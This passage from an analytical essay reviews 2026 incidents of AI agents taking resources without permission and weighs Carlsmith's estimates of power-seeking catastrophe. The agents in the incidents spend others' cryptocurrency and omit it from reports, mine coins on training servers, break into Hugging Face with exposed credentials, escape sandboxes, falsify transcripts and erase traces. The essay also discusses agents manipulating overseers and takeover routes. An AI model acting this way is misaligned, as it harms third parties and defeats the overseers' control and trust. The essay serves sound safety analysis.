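A version of the alloy project could combine the two. Researchers would give an agent many short sessions, a known need for computing time in November, and an approved way to request it. They would also leave open an unapproved way to lock in the hours, and have the manager refuse some requests. Varying the deadline would be most informative. If the agent protects the hours only for the report, it should make less effort to protect them when the deadline is close and stop once it has delivered the report. If it goes on protecting them afterwards,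 researchers would still have to rule out habit and a badly written rule in its notes, but they would have much better reason to suspect that it is keeping the hours for something else.

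## Recorded incidents in training and deployment

Developers and outside investigators have reported AI agents taking money, computing power or access without permission when nobody was testing for that behavior. Most of these incidents happened while a company was training or evaluating a model, and few happened in ordinary use. Useful questions about each incident are what the agent acquired, whether its instructions called for it, whether the resource served the current task or a later use, whether any arrangement outlasted the task, and who noticed.

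### Paying with somebody else's test money

In June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. The task included putting working code on Sepolia, a public network where developers test such apps with tokens that have no cash value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. Putting code there requires a fee in those tokens. The model had no funded account and no permission to spend anything, as Grigera Naón reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026). It first tried services that give developers free tokens. When that failed, it checked 362 accounts that weren't its own, found one with enough tokens, paid the fees from it and finished the task. Its final report didn't mention the payment. OpenAI discovered the payment three months later, in an audit of earlier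 runs.

This fits the instrumental explanation closely. The task required a resource, the permitted ways of getting it failed, and the model took what it needed to pay the fees. Agents in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks also took forbidden shortcuts far more often when they couldn't use the official route.

The model had considered whether it was allowed to do this, according to written reasoning quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The account's recovery phrase, which works like a password, was already public, so the model judged that the funds "could be stolen anytime" and were "effectively abandoned". The owner lost almost nothing, but an agent that decides for itself which property is abandoned could reason the same way about valuable property.

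The omission from the final report also matters because it meant nobody could object to the payment until the audit. The model may have been hiding the payment, or it may have left out a step that was no longer part of its reasoning.

### Mining on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) is the developers' account of how they built ROME, an open-source programming agent. Part of ROME's training was reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks in an isolated environment and earns rewards when its work passes tests.

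Early one morning, the firewall of the developers' cloud provider, Alibaba Cloud, reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing long calculations. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside break-in. But the violations kept recurring, and when the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs, they found that the traffic occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. They could see in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

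The agent had diverted graphics chips from training to mining cryptocurrency. It had also opened a remote-access channel to an outside address, which the developers call the most striking instance. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one. The mining raised the developers' costs and exposed them to legal trouble. In response, they put together a set of safety examples and used it in later training.

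### Whether the mining was instrumental

*Let It Flow* describes these actions as "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use during reinforcement learning. The phrase is nearly contradictory, because "instrumental" implies that the agent chose the actions as a means to a goal, and an agent doesn't choose side effects.

If the mining was a plan, the agent presumably reasoned that money is useful for almost any goal and that its hardware could earn some. The plan would have made sense only if the agent kept the coins where it or a later self could spend them. The developers mention no such wallet and no purchase in their description of the incident. Coins also wouldn't have raised the agent's reward, which depended on passing tests. The agent would therefore have gained nothing unless it could pass the wallet's password on to a later episode.

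Another possibility is that the agent was exploring. An agent in reinforcement learning has to try different actions to find out which ones bring reward, so it will sometimes do things that serve no purpose. The violations were varied and recurred with no clear pattern over time, which fits this explanation fairly well. If training had been rewarding the mining, we would expect it to have become steadily more common. But exploration alone doesn't explain the mining, because an agent that tries commands at random is very unlikely to set up a working mining operation.

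Imitation could explain ROME's behaviour. ROME had learned from an enormous amount of code and from terminal sessions posted on developer forums. Criminals who break into cloud servers often explore the internal network, set up a way back in and install cryptocurrency-mining software, and much technical writing describes how they do it. ROME did all three, which is probably why its developers first suspected a human intruder. An agent that has learned this sequence can repeat it without wanting the cryptocurrency, much as the vending-machine agent reported a daily fee to the FBI.

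Alternatively, the agent may have installed a software package that contained a hidden mining program. The logs would look similar, since the agent would still have started the steps that led to the traffic. That explanation fits the remote-access channel less easily, because the developers say the agent set up and used the channel.

Exploration and imitation together seem to me the best reading on the present evidence.

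Developers could test whether the agent was planning by rerunning saved versions of it in an environment where any earnings disappear, since a planner should then stop mining. Unlike the office agents, which almost never took a useless shortcut, ROME repeatedly did something that didn't help with its task. Its case is good evidence that an agent in training can divert valuable hardware without being asked, but weak evidence that agents plan for their future resources.

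### Accounts at four outside services

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the agents in isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

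Some of the agents reached the internet anyway. According to Fortune (2026), they found login details that people had left exposed and used them to enter four accounts at four services, one of which served as a temporary base. One of the services was Modal, which runs customers' code on its machines. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal attributes the breach to a flaw in a customer's code and says its own platform was not compromised.

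The agents did the most damage at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and some internal data. OpenAI calls all of this a byproduct of the agents' attempts to solve the evaluation.

The best independent source on the agents' reasons is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

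The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flags, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

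As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags, without the accounts, credentials and private code they took. An agent can evidently acquire resources because it mistakenly believes it needs them.

### What outlasted a single run

The events around the July attack also come closest to an arrangement that would keep resources available for later. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the server that supplied their software packages, and one of them created a lasting user account there. Agents kept using this access until 4 July, when their heavy use made the server unavailable. The failure led OpenAI's staff to the account, and they took the server offline the next day.

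An agent that wanted to keep its access for months would have had reason to use it sparingly. But many agents shared the server, so no single agent could ensure its continued access by limiting its own use. The two copies of the alloy agent overdrew their shared balance for the same reason.

In July, one agent posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the agents' message board, making them available in later evaluations. The agent that had started the board gave its notes on cheating to a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer, in a fairly literal sense a later self of that agent, became its designated successor and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the successor, directly or through other agents.

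The agents also developed shared signals, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, to coordinate how they divided their work. These signals resemble standing obligations if other agents treat them as binding, but METR doesn't describe them as a way to preserve any resource.

Some agents ran experiments to get information for the group, even though the experiments could have made them fail their own tasks. The buck-passing account can explain this if an agent's goal included the success of other agents. The agents may instead have been copying how people work together on technical forums, and the messages fit both explanations.

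Training may also help explain why a board reappeared. OpenAI notes that the research model behind the July board had trained during a period when agents already had an unintended board and internet access. Staff removed the old server's account and blocked the routes they knew about, but a new board appeared on 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed. If the model had learned in training to look for such a board, removing the old one would not have changed that habit.

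OpenAI staff noticed parts of this early. An internal team observed an agent using the board and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had found and contained the intruder, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first public statement.

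### Forcing a way to mostly public data

Outsiders found another group of incidents from traces that agents had left on public websites. In September 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that OpenAI agents had tried to break into databases while doing ordinary research tasks. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) lists Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico among the targets.

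Transluce and its collaborators soon found more incidents, which Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. Agents made two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education database and one on Canada's national library and archives. They also aggressively probed many other US government sites, sometimes breaking the sites' rules. The researchers saw no case in these records of an agent obtaining information that wasn't already public.

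Their evidence came from a web archive and a service that scans web addresses, so it could show what agents requested through those two services but not everything that happened on a target's own systems. Australia's government, which could see more of its own case, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public information, as Kovacs reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (2026).

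Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, then examined activity from March to 20 September and found that agents had accessed mostly public data from 55 websites. The agents also tried to create accounts, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). An account can remain useful after the question that prompted it has been answered, but these findings don't show that any agent tried to create one for that reason.

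Taking mostly public data by force looks like poor planning, and rewards during training offer a simpler explanation. In a similar case that OpenAI disclosed, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. Forlini reports that the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect, and didn't consistently flag how the model had obtained them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it still gives the reward, which makes the same cheat more likely next time. An agent trained this way could learn to bypass access controls habitually, and might do so even where an ordinary request would have worked.

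### A bill for $453

Agents can also spend their own principal's money without permission. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, used up a subscription's allowance, then wrote a program that ran on a pay-per-use account and spent $453 in one day. The account's key was in the agent's working folder because the user's own application needed it. The user had expected the agent to stop and ask before spending money, as Anthropic's Claude Code had always done.

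In the alloy laboratory's terms, this agent secured continued access when its supply ran out. It had the means to spend but no clear permission, a gap that Zhu and Wang's proposed credential checks are meant to close. The agent was also careless about the future, because a large unexpected bill could lose it the account. An agent that cared about next month's supply would have had reason to ask first. This is one user's description of one day, so it can show that such spending happens but not that it is common.

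### The cases compared

| Case | What agents acquired | Did the instructions call for it? | Current task or later use? | What outlasted the task? | Who noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Training hardware for mining, and remote access | No, and no task needed it | Neither is evident | Unknown | The cloud provider's firewall |
| Test cryptocurrency | Tokens for fees | The task needed fees, but the model had no permission to spend | Current task | Nothing known | OpenAI, in an audit three months later |
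| Package server, June and July | Administrator access | No | Current tasks, and use by other agents over eight days | A user account, until OpenAI shut the server down | A monitoring tool, then staff investigating an outage |
| Hugging Face and other services | Accounts, credentials and private code | No | Current tasks, partly through other agents | Credentials and notes on a shared board | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
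| Public databases | Mostly public data | It called for the data, but not for breaking in | Current task | Possibly some accounts | Outside researchers and the Australian government |
| Codex | $453 of paid computing | Not clearly | Current task | The program it wrote | The user |

Apart from ROME's mining, the current task is enough to explain the resources the agents took. Later use appears only among the ExploitGym agents, and it benefited other agents working at the same time or soon afterwards. No agent in these cases set a resource aside for a need it expected months later. That is weak evidence about long-term planning, since these agents were mostly working on short tasks and had little reason to plan that far ahead.

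### Why the number of cases is not a rate

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents of models acting against instructions or without authorisation. That count doesn't show how often its agents do so, because it also depends on how many runs there were and what share of incidents were detected. For example, if an agent oversteps once in 1,000 runs, a million runs produce 1,000 cases, and an audit that catches 2% of them records 20. An audit that catches every case would also record 20 if the agent overstepped once in 50,000 runs.

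According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July incident. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000, then 1.2% to 6% of the agents used the board and 0.7% to 3.5% joined the attack.

Most of the agents joined something that others had already started, so these percentages don't show how likely an agent working alone would be to attack somebody. The total might have been far smaller if nobody had set up the board. But an agent had set up a different board about five hours earlier, so the idea did not depend on one unusual run. The agents also came from several models, and agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for ways to cheat.

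Tests that count every run give better estimates of rates, but they cover a wider range of behaviour than resource acquisition. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on its cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating here means any prohibited or out-of-scope action that serves the task, whether or not the agent acquires anything.

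OpenAI reports that in another evaluation by the institute, two of 19 recorded events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involved another laboratory's models. Without the number of runs for each model, we can't tell which one oversteps more often.

### What went unrecorded

Most of the incidents on OpenAI's list took place in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. It started publishing these reports in September under a voluntary scheme described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A company that audits its old runs and publishes what it finds will appear to have more trouble than one that does neither, so OpenAI features prominently in this section partly because of its disclosures. Outside investigation is another reason. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, found 18 previously undisclosed websites that the agents had used between May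 and July, and he says in The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* that there is almost certainly more.

Even a well-studied incident has an incomplete record. METR's data left out a small part of the agents' communication. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and it admits that these were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI warns developers in *Misalignment monitoring* that its own automatic system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

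### What the agent was aiming at

Investigators can usually establish what an agent took, but finding out why is much harder. *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security found signs that agents had erased traces of their activity, but couldn't determine whether they did so deliberately. The UK institute found that models often failed to admit to cheating when questioned, so asking an agent about its actions doesn't settle why it took them.

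Written reasoning helps more. It shows that the cryptocurrency model considered the question of permission, and that the ExploitGym agents wanted to know how the scorer worked. But it mostly records how an agent got from one step to the next. An agent could write much the same thing whether it wanted to complete the assignment, wanted a high score or had learned never to give up.

The last of these is a realistic possibility. Mowshowitz discusses another internal OpenAI model, which the company had trained to work alone for long periods without giving up. On his reading, the model was just as persistent in trying to get past the limits of its isolated environment. A persistent agent will look for money or access whenever it lacks them, even if it places no value on having them later. Investigators would need to see what the agent does after the task is finished, while the resource is still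 available, to tell whether it wants to keep the resource. The records of these incidents mostly end before that point.

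## Estimates of how much this planning adds to catastrophic risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause a catastrophe by 2070. The estimate covers every kind of power-seeking, not only planning to secure resources for later use. It is still a good starting point because Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps, some of which depend on such planning much more than others.

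### From powerful agents to catastrophe

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at some kinds of work that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining or keeping power. They are the "strategic agents" in the table. Each probability there is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

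| Step | Probability (April 2021) | Depends on agents securing resources? |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic agents | 65% | No |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | No |
| It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than agents that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Yes |
| Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Yes |
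| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Yes, and on their keeping those resources |
| This is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | No |

Multiplying the six figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the figures for the separate steps as they were.

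Halving the probability that deployed agents seek power on a trillion-dollar scale, from 65% to 32.5%, lowers the product to 2.6%, as would halving the probability of any other step. But someone who doubts that agents will seek power should probably lower the probabilities of all three steps that depend on it. Halving all three gives 0.6%, while raising each to 80% gives 25%. Two people who disagree about this one question could therefore reach estimates about forty times apart.

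Some of the uncertainty in the 2021 figures is gone, because companies now build and deploy agents that plan long tasks, write software and break into computer systems. Treating the first two rows of the table as certain and keeping the other figures gives an overall risk of 9.9%.

Carlsmith describes the estimate as highly unstable. Using low and high figures for every step gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. Splitting an argument into many steps can also bias the result, because people are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. As a check, Carlsmith condensed the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only slightly reassuring, because Carlsmith chose both sets of figures and already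 knew the first answer when choosing the second.

### Taking power and keeping it

An AI system can do harm without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to town A but not town B, although its designers wanted it to supply both. People in town B might suffer badly, but humanity's future would not be at risk. The system would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take it off the grid.

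Planning for later matters most in the step to permanent disempowerment. Agents could do a trillion dollars of damage by taking resources for immediate use, but unless that damage killed nearly everyone, people could recover once the agents had used up or lost those resources. To disempower humanity permanently, the agents would have to keep the resources they took.

Suppose this step would have a probability of 10% instead of 40% if agents never planned to keep resources. The whole product would then be 1.3%, so such planning would account for three quarters of the risk. The 10% is invented, and Carlsmith's figures don't separate taking power from keeping it. It is even less clear how much standing obligations contribute, since a rule or contract that binds an agent's later sessions adds to this risk only if it helps the agent keep resources that people want back.

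### Whether small faults grow into large ones

Thorstad calls one common defence of the middle steps the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that developers will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He objects that ordinary misalignment need not reach the scale required for the strongest of his three versions of convergence.

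Some of the failures Thorstad discusses even work against long-term planning. One agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. In new surroundings it kept chopping as fast as possible and deforested them. The habit was harmful, but it used up the agent's future supply rather than securing it. Thorstad expects such failures to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. His argument also relies on language models understanding instructions well.

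Carlsmith thinks the real difficulty is getting an AI to want what people want, not getting it to understand what they want. The incidents of 2026 support him. The cryptocurrency model considered whether it had permission before it spent somebody else's tokens. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that a Claude agent created a fake user to persuade a software maintainer that its malicious request was reasonable. But no recorded incident comes anywhere near disempowering humanity, so Thorstad's doubt about scale stands.

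Carlsmith and Thorstad also draw different lessons from human restraint, such as Thorstad's unwillingness to rob a bank. Carlsmith replies to a similar objection that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people often don't seek power because it is hard to get, and a very capable agent would find it easier. The example supports the point about effort, but picking up the cheque harms nobody, so it doesn't show that people would take a billion dollars from others if that were just as easy.

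Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thorstad argues that a catastrophic claim needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that nobody has supplied one. Carlsmith never claimed to have proved it, and gave the step to disempowerment a 40% probability. Thorstad offers no figure of his own, but if his objections persuaded someone to cut that probability to 4%, Carlsmith's overall estimate would fall tenfold, to 0.5%. Most people would still want to do something about a one-in-200 chance of losing control of the future.

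### What AI researchers believe

Surveys can show how far these arguments have spread. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, out of 1,090 invited by email. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. About two thirds of the participants were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

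Participants rated their knowledge of several ideas on a five-point scale. For instrumental convergence, 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 16% presumably knew a little. These detailed results don't support the claim in the survey's abstract that only 21% had heard of the idea.

Many participants accepted part of the thesis without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, which is compatible with taking them seriously.

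People who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their views barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

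A much larger survey, by the research group AI Impacts, covered thousands of researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress above 10%. That question covers far more than agents that secure resources, since a respondent might have been thinking, for example, of terrorists using AI to design a weapon.

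### Christiano's warning

Individual forecasts vary even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses ranging from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who write about AI risk). The heads of several AI companies have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% while continuing to build more powerful systems.

Paul Christiano gave one of the most alarming recent forecasts in November 2026, when he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary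 person trying to stop the US military.

A week later, in an interview published by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. He also estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that he thinks a superintelligence built at full speed would have a more than 30% chance of taking over.

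Shivaune Field reports that Christiano expects bad behaviour because training rewards systems for high scores rather than for helping people. He changed his mind about timing partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Those results are strong evidence that capability is growing quickly, but not much evidence of whether capable agents will try to keep resources against people's wishes. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

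In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, people will probably have longer to notice and correct dangerous behaviour, and organisations will be slower to give agents budgets and accounts. Their argument is less reassuring about resources that agents take for themselves, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials nobody had given them.

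### What surveys and forecasts can establish

A survey can show what a group of people believed at a certain time and whether they knew the arguments. It can also show that researchers disagree, so nobody should present either confidence or dismissal as the view of the whole field. But a survey of beliefs can't measure how often catastrophe happens, because nobody has observed a set of civilisations that built superintelligent agents. Low response rates can also make the sample unrepresentative. When nine in ten people don't answer, those who do may be unusually worried about the risk or unusually annoyed by others' concern about it.

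Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check afterwards. A takeover would be strong evidence, but it would come too late to be useful, and a year without one is only weak evidence. Suppose somebody gives Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 1% an even chance of being right. After a year without a takeover, the probability that Christiano's figure is right should drop only from 50% to 48%, because such a year was likely under either forecast.

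The estimates are also of different events. Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by a particular route before 2070, Christiano estimated the chance of a takeover within a year, and AI Impacts asked about catastrophic outcomes in general, so an average of the three would have no clear meaning. Forecasts are more useful when they give separate steps and reasons, because new evidence can then change one part of the estimate. For example, a finding that agents keep resources after finishing their tasks should raise the probabilities of the middle steps in Carlsmith's argument without changing the others.

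### Long horizons and unreliable supplies

Long horizons raise the risk because they give an agent more time to benefit from whatever it acquires. Carlsmith expects agents with short horizons to have weaker reasons to deceive people or gather resources, and to give up power more readily once they have finished using it.

The alloy laboratory could shorten its agent's planning horizon by splitting the year's project into twelve monthly assignments and having the manager hold the hours for November. The agent working on each assignment would then not need to protect those hours, but it also would not warn the manager in March that they were running out, so the manager would have to do that planning.

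One wider problem Carlsmith sees is that there will be demand for agents with long horizons, because people want AI systems to run factories, companies and long experiments. Training on tasks with many steps may also produce a long horizon whether or not developers want one. The second problem he sees is that a very capable agent can do a lot of harm in a short time.

Supplying resources openly weakens a different part of the incentive, because an agent that can rely on getting what it needs has less reason to secure a private supply. The break-even calculation from the informal argument shows how the two remedies combine. Suppose again that a supply brings the agent a gain of g at every later step. The table shows the most the agent would give up to remove the risk of losing that supply permanently.

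| Discount factor | 10% risk of loss at each step | 1% risk of loss at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90.8g | 49.7g |
| 0.9 | 4.7g | 0.8g |

Making the supply ten times safer removes less than half of the incentive for the agent with the long horizon, but more than four fifths for the one with the shorter horizon. Shortening the horizon and making the supply safer together reduce the incentive from 90.8g to 0.8g. Open supply alone is therefore a fairly weak remedy for the agents that worry people most.

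Giving ordinary agents a generous supply of resources has some experimental support. In the office tasks, two Gemini models took forbidden shortcuts much less often once they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, even though they still didn't get the missing resource. One drawback is that a generous supply also helps an agent with harmful goals.

### Goals that no amount satisfies

An agent whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible can always use more computing power, however much people provide. A spending limit restricts what such an agent can get through its account, but doesn't change its goal. A limit would have helped the user who received a $453 bill from Codex.

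Spending limits don't cover the credentials and free accounts that Zhu and Wang describe, and they are less effective when many agents work together. A $20 limit seems safe for one agent, but 1,000 such agents can pool their budgets and spend $20,000. Developers therefore need to limit the whole group's spending as well as each agent's.

Carlsmith mentions one other option, which is to try to give agents goals that benefit less from each extra resource. The earlier example compared a moderate plan that is certain to produce 100 units with an extreme plan that produces 1,000 units or nothing. An agent that values every unit equally prefers the extreme plan once its chance of success is above 10%. If the agent's satisfaction grows only with the square root of the number of units, that threshold rises to almost 32%. The agent would then leave people alone in more situations, but greater capability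 could still raise the extreme plan's chance of success above the threshold.

This remedy also requires developers to control what the agent learns to want. Carlsmith doubts that they can do so reliably with current methods, which search for systems that perform well but don't directly set those systems' goals. Spending limits don't require this control, because people can enforce them from outside the agent.

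### Control that people cannot take back

The danger is greatest when people can no longer take away an agent's resources. Carlsmith imagines an AI system with so many backup copies of itself that people couldn't remove them all without shutting down the internet or destroying every computer, and so might have to share power with it. An agent with long-term goals could also behave well for years after deployment because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk, so its good conduct would be poor evidence that people could still stop it.

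Estimates of existential risk leave out less dramatic losses of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this broader definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and well before anyone builds a superintelligence. If the alloy agent signs a two-year contract that uses up the laboratory's budget, the manager can no longer start the next project, even if the agent shuts down that afternoon.

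Permissions that expire are a good remedy for arrangements that nobody notices. OpenAI took three months to discover that its model had spent somebody else's cryptocurrency, and a manager could easily forget a login for just as long. If each permission ends unless a person renews it, forgetting one is safe. However, the agent must not be able to change the expiry date. The agents that controlled OpenAI's package server could create a lasting account there, so they might well have extended an expiry date too.

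Expiring permissions also give an agent a reason to resist, because it might lose its resources at each renewal date. An agent that plans far ahead would give up a lot to avoid that. Short-term permissions therefore work best when agents doing legitimate work can count on renewal.

An agent might also try to influence the person who decides on renewal. Clark treats human override as a setback for an agent with a settled goal. If that goal is to promote human welfare, Clark adds, the agent would have a strong reason not to destroy humanity but a much weaker reason not to manipulate the few people who can stop it.

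Suppose an agent promotes the welfare of a million people, and ten of them can override it. Even if manipulation destroyed everything good in the lives of those ten, the agent would count this as a loss of only 0.001%. It would therefore gain by manipulating them if freedom from interference increased what it could achieve by more than that. This example assumes that the agent simply adds up everyone's welfare, that manipulation harms only the overseers, and that total welfare can stand in for the most the agent could achieve. Clark stipulates the last assumption. The example also leaves out the chance that people catch the agent.

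Giving the override to more people would help only gradually. Deterring manipulation that gained the agent 1% would require 10,000 of the million to hold it. Clark thinks the most promising solution is an agent that expects human correction to be useful, because it would lose something by disabling correction, however few overseers there were. Another possibility is an agent that can't rank some outcomes against each other, as in a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that accept shutdown. Clark's argument assumes that an agent can compare all outcomes on a single scale, so it doesn't apply to such an agent.

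Clark says the practical task is to limit what is lost when a veto is used and to make the veto hard to evade. The alloy laboratory could save the agent's results and publish whatever was finished, so that stopping in October wouldn't waste the year's work. It could also have somebody outside the project check the logins, which would make evasion harder. The laboratory could do both without knowing the agent's final goal.

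### Agents in competition

Competition can encourage an agent to secure resources before others take them. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders locked away ramps they had no obvious use for, because the seekers could use them to climb over the hiders' walls.

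This was a simple simulation, and the agents may not have planned in any deep sense. But it shows a limit of open supply, since giving the hiders more ramps wouldn't have removed their reason to keep ramps away from the seekers. Reservations with a fee and a release date would discourage hoarding by agents that are only guarding against a shortage, but would do less to discourage it among agents whose goals conflict.

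Competition can also restrain agents. An attempt to take everything is more likely to fail if equally capable agents oppose it, and some of those agents may work for people. That protection disappears if the agents cooperate, as many agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

Carlsmith also worries about competition among developers. If safeguards make a system slower or less capable, companies that use them may fall behind those that don't. Each of the remedies above has this effect to some degree. For example, a company that stops its agents every hour for approval will get less work from them than a rival that lets them run all night.

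### Managing a need that remains

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that people should treat instrumental goals as features to manage, not as faults that technical work can remove. He uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which holds that certain conditions must be met if something is to achieve its end. People give an AI system its ends through design, training and use. When an end takes a long time to achieve in a particular environment, some conditions become necessary for it. For example, a year of simulations requires computing time throughout the year, whether a person or an AI runs them.

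Fourie is right about the need, but an agent can meet it in more than one way. The alloy agent needs computing time, which it can get without opening a second account. Developers can't remove the need without abandoning the project, but they can reasonably try to train agents to get permission before meeting it. They can also choose shorter tasks, which create fewer needs of this kind.

He also allows that behaviour can look like an instrumental goal but come from an accidental combination of training, user requests and infrastructure. ROME's cryptocurrency mining fits this description better, because nothing in its tasks required money. Shorter planning horizons and dependable supplies of resources would do little to prevent such accidents, and restricting what the training machines can access would do more.

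OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains such models without live internet access. The pause shows that the company could still stop its own systems and was willing to accept the delay.

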